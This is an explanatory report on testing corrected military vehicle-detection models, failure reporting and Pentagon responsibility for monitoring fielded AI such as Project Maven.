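Showing with 95% confidence that the corrected model misses fewer than 1% of vehicles takes 299 encounters without a miss. Engineers often use the shortcut 3/p, which gives 300 when p, the miss rate to rule out, is 1%. A much smaller test is unconvincing because a model that still missed 3% of vehicles would get through 50 encounters without a miss more than one time in five.

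The test is also hard to pass for models that really have improved. The table shows how often they would pass, and how that changes if the team runs a longer test that allows one or two misses. Passing any of these tests would support the same claim, that the miss rate is below 1%.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
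|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it restarts the count after each miss, a model with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The rules for classifying misses also need to be settled beforehand. A FRACAS report ends by classifying the failure as relevant or not, which determines whether it counts in the reliability figures. A team that needs one more clean week could be tempted to blame every new miss on ice. If the ice and altitude problems remain and the misses they cause count, the miss rate will be 0.75% even after a perfect repair of the labels, and the model will have only about a one-in-ten chance of passing the 299-encounter test.

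The encounters must also be independent and typical. Flying past the same ten parked trucks 30 times does not count as 300 independent encounters, and a test in a light dusting of snow is weak evidence of performance in deep snow. At ten confirmed encounters a day, the test takes 30 days, and the snow may melt before it ends. The team could continue on a snowy training range, with friendly vehicles, or in simulation. Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Defense AI with Simulation-Driven CI/CD*, propose running simulated missions automatically before each release. They work for General Atomics, a maker of military drones, and acknowledge that differences between simulation and reality can hide important failures.

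### Why earlier test results no longer fully apply

Retraining a model to correct one failure can cause new errors in other conditions, so its earlier performance record may no longer apply. It usually adjusts a large share of the model's parameters, and the same parameters handle snow, sand and forest. A model that has learned to recognise a white rectangle as a snow-covered truck might start to flag pale greenhouse roofs as trucks in summer. By contrast, changing the solder in a camera doesn't affect its lens motor, so the motor's 5,000 trouble-free hours still count.

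Dorn and colleagues warn that even small changes in training data, training settings or computing equipment can make results inconsistent. The Department of Defense adds that rapid configuration changes make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests.

The team can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on stored images from the 2,000 encounters over bare ground, provided none of them were in the training data. Suppose the old version missed 8 vehicles and the new one misses 9, with only 3 missed by both. The totals are close, but the new version has corrected 5 misses and introduced 6, so the team has to check which kinds of vehicle it now misses. This test covers only conditions the fleet has already recorded, so it can't show how the new version would perform over a salt flat that no aircraft has visited.

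Fast updates make verification harder. If developers released a model every six days, the pace claimed for the Navy's mine-hunting drones, the model in the 30-day snow test would be five versions old by the end. The team could add the snow encounters to the protected reference test set described earlier to get a result on the day of release. But repeated use makes the set less trustworthy, because developers will start choosing the versions that do well on it.

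Correcting an autonomous weapon can also require a new approval. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, quotes the rule that a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the earlier review covered. Retraining for slightly more snow might fall within the old approval, but retraining for a new class of target probably would not.

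### Adaptations and practice in 2025 and 2026

Published work adapts related methods to machine learning more than it adapts FRACAS itself. The closest match is a framework from the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) for responding to AI failures in robots, aircraft and medical devices. After finding the root cause, engineers retrain the model, check the repair in realistic simulation against data from the physical system, test similar cases, and keep watching for the failure to return. In the snow example, testing similar cases matters because a model that has learned to recognise snow-covered trucks may still miss trucks under frost or pale dust. Exponent sells such investigations and gives no results from using the framework.

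*The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail before it does, for machine learning. If the list includes "labellers skip partly hidden vehicles", the team investigating vehicles missed in snow can start by checking the labels. If the team finds a failure that was not on the list, engineers can add it.

In *Integrating FRACAS and FMECA with Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use AI to analyse FRACAS records. Similar software could help group operators' free-text complaints, such as "lost it in the white stuff" and "no box on truck, snow".

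The Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit covers much of the loop. Its overview tells programmes to monitor sources of drift, changes in context, misuse and the loss of operators' skills. Programmes should also have procedures for switching off a system or returning it to an earlier version, retrain it often enough to stay relevant, set conditions for retiring it, and record near misses in an incident repository. The overview sets no miss rates or deadlines. It also has no separate step for showing that a correction removed the failure that prompted it, so a programme could follow the whole list without running the 299-encounter test.

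The 18th Airborne Corps and its developers followed the loop informally when they dealt with Maven's weather problem, but no published test shows how well the repair worked.

In May 2026 a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and remediate AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as part of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, "incident" would cover unintended harm that an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause, behaviour beyond the limits set for it, and a material loss of performance. The definition is wide enough to include performance drift, and "could foreseeably cause" appears to cover near misses. Somebody would still have to decide whether a rise in misses from 0.4% to 3% under snow is "material".

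The text was a draft when Wiley described it, and Wiley noted that no federal programme then comprehensively monitored AI incidents. According to LawAI, the previous year's act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, which helps to set a baseline but does not collect failures from the field. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656 (text on GovInfo), lists AI incidents that call for notice to the Department, including any for which the Secretary decides timely notice is necessary to protect national security.

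### Burden, blame and secrecy

The software should save the record automatically when an operator rejects a detection or marks a miss, and an engineer should write one report for each group of failures. If operators instead wrote a ten-minute report on every wrong output, a crew that saw 50 in a shift would spend more than eight hours on paperwork. The Reliability Analysis Center warns that a large programme can still produce enough failure data to overwhelm its managers, and suggests a monthly report on the ten most significant failures.

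In the snow example, cutting the miss rate from 3% to 0.4% would mean detecting about ten more vehicles in every 400 encounters. Checking 299 encounters at five minutes each would take about 25 hours, on top of the analysis, relabelling and retraining. That work is worthwhile if the unit faces months of snow, but not if the thaw is a week away, when a restriction would be enough.

A faulty model can appear corrected when crews stop reporting its failures for fear of blame. Suppose crews report all 12 misses in January. A commander then criticises them for relying on the software, and in February they report only 3 of 12 misses. The recorded miss rate falls from 3% to 0.75%, although the model hasn't changed. The encounters used to verify a correction should therefore come from an independent check, not from voluntary reports.

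Suppliers have their own reasons for caution. FRACAS reports also class each failure as chargeable or not, which roughly means whether it counts against the contractor's equipment, so a supplier has an interest in blaming a miss on misuse. The House draft would protect people who report in good faith, including contractors and subcontractors, but only from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley, which advises contractors, thinks this may offer less security than they hope for, and suggests that broad reporting could make companies hesitate to share unfinished models with the government. That would be a loss, since early testing by users is one of the least expensive ways to find failures.

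A collection of failure reports would be very useful to an enemy because it lists the conditions in which each model misses vehicles. The Pentagon has become more cautious even with much less specific material. The summary *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon withdrew weapons test reports from public access in August 2026 because adversaries could use AI to assemble unclassified details into profiles of weaknesses.

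Too much secrecy, however, defeats the purpose of the collection, because other programmes can't learn from the reports. One compromise is to limit a report on an uncorrected failure to the units that use the model and the people repairing it. Once the correction has passed its test, other programmes could receive a short version without locations or miss rates. Another developer would then learn that labellers had skipped snow-covered vehicles and could check its own training set. The short version would still need protection, because models not yet checked might have the same weakness.

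## Who is responsible for monitoring US military AI after fielding?

The organisation that owns a military AI system is mainly responsible for monitoring it after fielding. Several other Pentagon offices set standards, run tests or give advice. Public rules set out what each office must do, but they are not evidence of how well the offices do it. The evidence on Project Maven, the case outsiders can follow best, comes mostly from the trade press.

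### Rules that bind and guidance that advises

Department of Defense (DoD) offices must follow directives, instructions and manuals, while guidebooks are only advisory. Two binding documents contain most of the duties that apply after fielding. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs weapons that choose their own targets and weapons that use some autonomy to attack targets an operator has chosen. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing (testing under realistic conditions) of AI-enabled systems. Its parent document, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), covers operational testing in general.

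| Body | Duty after fielding | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Military department or agency that owns the system | "will provide for monitoring" that shows when changes call for new tests | Directive |
| Programme manager | Set "the criteria that will trigger" new tests and reports on performance | Manual |
| Service test agencies | "Enable timely detection of data drift" and support monitoring | Manual |
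| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Set "standards for data collection post-fielding and monitoring and assessment by programs" | Directive |
| Undersecretary for research and engineering, who oversees developmental testing | Coordinate with the owner and DOT&E on monitoring | Directive |
| CDAO | "Monitors and evaluates AI capabilities" in weapons, advises the defense secretary and issues testing guidance | Directive and manual |
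| Combatant commanders | Use weapons in a way "consistent with their design, testing, certification" and training | Directive |
| Suppliers | What their contracts require | Contracts |

The programme manager has the most practical work. Under the manual, a system's test strategy must include a monitoring plan and list the measures that testers will re-evaluate after fielding because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat. The manager must also give testers access to the training data and the trained models.

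Each service has a test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, that is separate from its programme offices. The manual requires these agencies to keep a set of test data that the developers never see, much like the protected reference set described earlier, and this test set should grow over time. The agencies must also support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

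DOT&E is a small office that Congress created in 1983 to check the services' testing. Its director reports directly to the defense secretary and approves the operational test plans of programmes on an oversight list. The director can also order programmes to collect data after the first operational test. The directive makes DOT&E responsible for the standards for monitoring, but leaves the monitoring itself to the programmes.

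The CDAO's duty to monitor is narrower than it sounds, because the clause refers back to a paragraph on system safety, protection against tampering and cybersecurity. It is therefore weak support for claiming that the CDAO must track how many vehicles a model misses.

Much of the most detailed material on drift is non-binding advice. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, from the developmental test office, warns programmes to keep test teams funded after fielding but does not require it. The CDAO's 2024 advice to keep testing after deployment is also non-binding. A September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies that apply, but cannot add duties to it. A programme that disbanded its test team would break a rule only if it could then no longer meet the manual's requirements.

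Suppliers owe the Pentagon what their contracts require, so the manual tells testers to help shape contracts that give the government the models, training data and training settings it needs to check a developer's results. Federal law generally bars a contractor's employees from conducting the operational test of their own major system. After fielding, a supplier may know more about a model than anyone in government and still have no duty to look for drift unless the contract requires it.

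### Which systems the rules cover

The duties depend on what kind of system contains the AI. The same vehicle detector can fall under different rules on different aircraft.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes, usually with a senior review before fielding | Yes |
| Armed drone that attacks only targets an operator selects | Yes, without the senior review | Yes |
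| Unarmed drone that finds vehicles for analysts | No | Yes |
| Language model that summarises intelligence reports | No | No, because the manual excludes generative AI |

The strictest check on monitoring applies only to weapons in the first row. Before such a weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" to catch changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way people use the weapon. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised defences that intercept attacks on a ship or base. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. After a waiver, the owner still has a general duty to monitor under a different section of the directive, but no senior official has to confirm beforehand that the monitoring exists.

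Whether the directive covers the Maven Smart System is less clear. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven is software that people use on a screen. But the directive also counts "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, and Maven passes targets towards weapons. A Pentagon lawyer could argue for either reading. The manual covers Maven's recognition models because it applies to AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon acquires, whether or not they are weapons. It does not cover Maven's language models, but the Department of Defense plans to extend it when test methods for such models mature.

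### What an owner could leave unmeasured

An owner could follow the directive without measuring recall. The directive's monitoring clause concerns changes that might make a weapon attack the wrong targets or become open to interference. In the earlier netting example, the model's recall halved while its precision stayed the same. A weapon using that model would attack no more wrong targets than before, so the clause gives the weapon's owner little reason to act.

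Other parts of the directive support the opposite reading. It defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function and lists decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes, so a collapse in recall is a failure. But it also says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", which leaves the owner to decide how many missed targets are too many.

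The manual comes closer to what earlier sections described. It names precision and recall as measures and requires testers to help evaluate changes caused by model drift. However, it doesn't set a minimum for either measure or specify how many labels to collect or how often to check. A programme manager could satisfy the manual by choosing "recall below 70%" as the trigger for new tests, but then collect only operators' corrections. These almost never reveal a missed vehicle, so the trigger would never go off.

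The required level of certainty is also unspecified. Scharre (2023), an expert on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 directive no longer requires testing to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, only to provide "sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement. The monitoring clause uses the same phrase. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of vehicles takes 299 encounters without a miss at 95% confidence but only 161 at 80%, and an owner could call either level sufficient.

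One argument for this vagueness is that no single threshold could suit both a missile-defence radar and a drone that counts trucks, and a central office would struggle to choose sensible thresholds for hundreds of systems. But if nobody outside the programme reviews the thresholds, the people whose work is being tested also decide what counts as passing.

### Maven's move to the CDAO

Maven shows how hard it can be to trace responsibility for monitoring from one office to the next. The programme began in 2017 under the Pentagon's undersecretary for intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how officials split it in 2022 between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced the computer-vision models, and the CDAO, which paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text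 functions.

On 7 November 2023, NGA's share of Project Maven became a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). The Maven Smart System is a separate Palantir software platform that displays detections from NGA's models along with many other kinds of data.

In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform also become a programme of record. The memo moved its oversight from NGA to the CDAO within 30 days and gave future contracting with Palantir to the Army, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that the memo gave officials almost two dozen instructions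 to complete by the end of September.

| Instruction | Deadline | Public evidence by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Move oversight from NGA to the CDAO | 8 April | The platform had a programme director inside the CDAO by early August |
| Move all contracts to the Army's existing agreement with Palantir | 30 September | No clear confirmation |
| Make the platform a programme of record | 30 September | Officials were still weighing options in August; no clear confirmation since |

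The first instruction has evidently been carried out, though perhaps not within 30 days. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported on 5 August that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had recently taken the job. It also quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which suggests that the move to a programme of record was unfinished less than two months before the deadline. Feinberg had told the undersecretary for research and engineering to adjust the timelines if a task would harm delivery to the troops, so a late transition would not necessarily breach the memo.

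Later reports describe the platform's growth. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was spreading into logistics and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new licence opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, from 1 October. Before that, only certain commands had access, and only through a secret network. Neither development shows which office signed the contracts or whether the programme-of-record status came through on time.

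The CDAO may not keep the platform for long. CSIS reports that the memo also asked Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, to consider making a future office for joint command and control its "permanent home". The baselines, labels and threshold settings that monitoring depends on could be lost in each move unless someone is assigned to hand them over.

### Who measures Maven's accuracy now?

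The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly which office measures the accuracy of Maven's recognition models, and the rules and the memo support only an informed guess.

Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear accountability for performance. That implies Solsbury's office should have a plan for monitoring the platform. She may well have a testing staff, but her official description, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, gives her the job of working with the services to expand and integrate the platform.

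The memo reportedly moves responsibility for the platform, but it is unclear whether NGA's computer-vision models moved with it. NGA has the imagery analysts, whom Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, credited with making the models more accurate and more confident in detecting threats, according to ExecutiveGov. If NGA still makes the models, it remains best placed to measure their accuracy, but the CDAO runs the software in which users accept or reject the detections.

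Suppose an analyst in Germany sees a box labelled "launcher" on the Maven screen and rejects it. The box may come from NGA's model or from an outside company's software, since CSIS describes a demonstration in which Palantir brought an external system's detections into the platform. The rejection is useful only if it reaches that model's owner, along with the image and the model's version number. In 2024, Central Command's version of Maven alone drew on 179 data sources. An office that owned only the display could report every rejection and still be unable to tell which model had become worse.

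The memo also made Michael's directorate the platform's "authorizing official" in place of NGA. This official accepts the security risk of running software on military networks and can stop a system. But the approval concerns security, and a secure model can still miss many of its targets.

The 18th Airborne Corps had a clearer arrangement, in which a separate firm, MORSE, was responsible for continuous testing. Nothing public shows whether that arrangement carried over to the department-wide programme, which had more than 100,000 users by September. More users provide more corrections to learn from, but a smaller share of the people who click "accept" are trained imagery analysts. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps encourages each command to name an implementation lead and will publish an implementation plan separately, after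 access has already been given.

Monitoring may be weakest for Maven's language models, because the manual's testing rules exclude them. The platform has relied on Anthropic's Claude, but CSIS reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in 2026 and that President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A replacement would write different summaries and make different mistakes, so the old baseline would no longer apply. Someone would have to build a new one, with no binding instructions for doing so.

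### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 94 people to 46. He said a review had found redundant work and that he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties, including setting standards for monitoring under the directive, but has about half the staff to carry them out.

DOT&E's workload has not halved along with its staff. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) cites a count of more than 685 AI projects with links to weapon systems. DOT&E oversees only selected programmes, so it never sees most of these projects. If it oversaw them all, each member of staff would have about 15, compared with about seven before the cut. This estimate ignores contractors and does not measure the quality of oversight, but a higher load per person makes detailed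 checks of monitoring data less likely.

In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the CDAO under the undersecretary for research and engineering, who already oversaw the developmental test office. That undersecretary now oversees the offices that run Maven, write guidance on testing AI and assess developmental testing. DOT&E, which lost half its staff, is the main Pentagon test office outside that chain of command.

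The CDAO's position is awkward for the same reason. The directive asks it to monitor AI in weapons and advise the defense secretary, but since 2026 it has also run Maven, one of the department's largest AI programmes. If Maven's accuracy fell, the CDAO would be responsible for warning the secretary about its own product.

The CDAO's leadership has also changed quickly. Douglas Matty ran the office from April to December 2025, and Andrew Mapes then served as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon names Cameron Stanley next AI chief*. Stanley, named as the next chief, worked in the intelligence undersecretary's office from late 2021 to early 2024 and led Project Maven for part of that time, so he knows that programme well.

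Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritised speed. It called for new commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. In a speech reprinted in AI Spectrum India's *Pentagon moves to fast track AI, names new chief digital officer*, Hegseth told the CDAO to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for its leading projects and report on them at least monthly. He said these metrics would become benchmarks for programmes across the department.

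Officials respond to what their superiors measure. Suppose a manager can release an update this month or spend another month testing it in snow. The next velocity report would show the delay, but missed detections in snow would appear only if someone had funded an audit to find them. A monthly report on precision and recall, written by someone other than the manager, would remove much of that imbalance.

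Congress has moved partly in the other direction. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a cross-functional team under the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027. A shared framework would make results from different programmes easier to compare, but until it exists, each programme can define "accuracy" in its own way. The act also puts the CDAO, which runs Maven, in charge of writing the standard. A House draft for the following year would add the incident reports described in the previous section.

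### Independent monitoring or monitoring by the programme?

Those who want independent monitoring argue mainly from incentives. A programme manager who reports a fall in accuracy may lose money, users or a promotion, and a supplier may lose the next contract. Congress gave DOT&E a separate reporting line to the defense secretary for this reason. The National Academies' committee argued for testing throughout a system's life and wanted the Air Force to name a senior champion for AI testing, which would give testing more weight inside the service but not independence from it. The Defense Science Board's point that many lessons emerge only after formal testing also supports the case for independent monitoring, since independent testers have usually moved on by then.

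Former officials have also criticised the haste of Maven's transition. One, whom DefenseScoop did not name, suspected that it had left "a lot of flaws" in security and asked how anyone knew the system was as secure as it should be. The official identified no specific flaw, and the concern was about intrusion rather than accuracy. The question is still fair, because the Pentagon declined to answer questions, citing operational security.

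The argument for leaving monitoring to the programme is that it has better access and can act faster. The programme already has the images, the model and the engineers, while an outside office has to ask for them. By the time that office has clearances and a test plan, the model may have changed several times. Stanley has complained that security approvals alone can take up to 18 months, long enough for six of the 18th Airborne Corps' 90-day cycles. Slow monitoring would leave soldiers using a model known to be faulty, and the directive requires proof that autonomous weapons can be "reprogrammed with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour.

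Another argument for having the programme monitor its own system is accountability, since a programme manager can treat accuracy as somebody else's problem if an independent office measures it. Feinberg's memo reflects this view by putting performance, oversight and management under one programme. Emelia Probasco, who studied the corps' use of Maven, told DefenseScoop that the timeline felt aggressive but that the system was growing because people like it. Its popularity is some evidence that it is useful, since soldiers once unplugged a version they found useless. But users mostly do not know what the software misses, so popularity is poor evidence of recall.

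The two sides disagree less about daily monitoring than about who checks the results. An outside office could not review thousands of detections a week for every model, and few people propose it, but it can recheck a small random sample. Suppose a programme reviews 2,000 detections in a quarter and records 1,700 as correct, a precision of 85%, but 200 of those 1,700 were false detections. The true precision is then 75%. An auditor who relabels 100 of the 2,000 records at random would expect to find about ten such errors, and at a minute per record the work would take less than two hours. Even if only 40 records were mislabelled, the auditor would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one.

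That check covers only what the programme chose to record. To estimate missed targets, the auditor would also need to sample images from the raw recordings, including those from flights on which crews had turned the model off. Access to recordings therefore matters more to an auditor than a large staff. The manual already gives testers grounds to demand data, but it is unclear whether an office of 46 people, or a service test agency with a full schedule of new weapons, would do so.

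Someone also has to be able to act on a bad result. A DOT&E report can embarrass a programme's managers, but a combatant commander can stop relying on a model the same day. The directive makes commanders responsible for using weapons consistently with their testing, so they need to know what the tests covered and when the results stopped applying. An auditor who sends findings only to Washington would leave out the commanders, who can act fastest.

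### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence addresses similar issues in a single policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, whose first part it published in November 2024. The policy applies to AI across defence, so the distinction between weapons and other systems matters less than it does in Directive 3000.09. It requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are accountable for how their organisation applies the rules.

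A named officer would be useful in cases like Maven, where responsibility for models, software, contracts and security has been spread across several offices. The British arrangement makes responsibility easier to trace, but it does not make the monitoring independent, because the officer belongs to the organisation that uses the AI. Britain also fields fewer such systems than the United States, and a structure that works for a few programmes might become a formality across several hundred.
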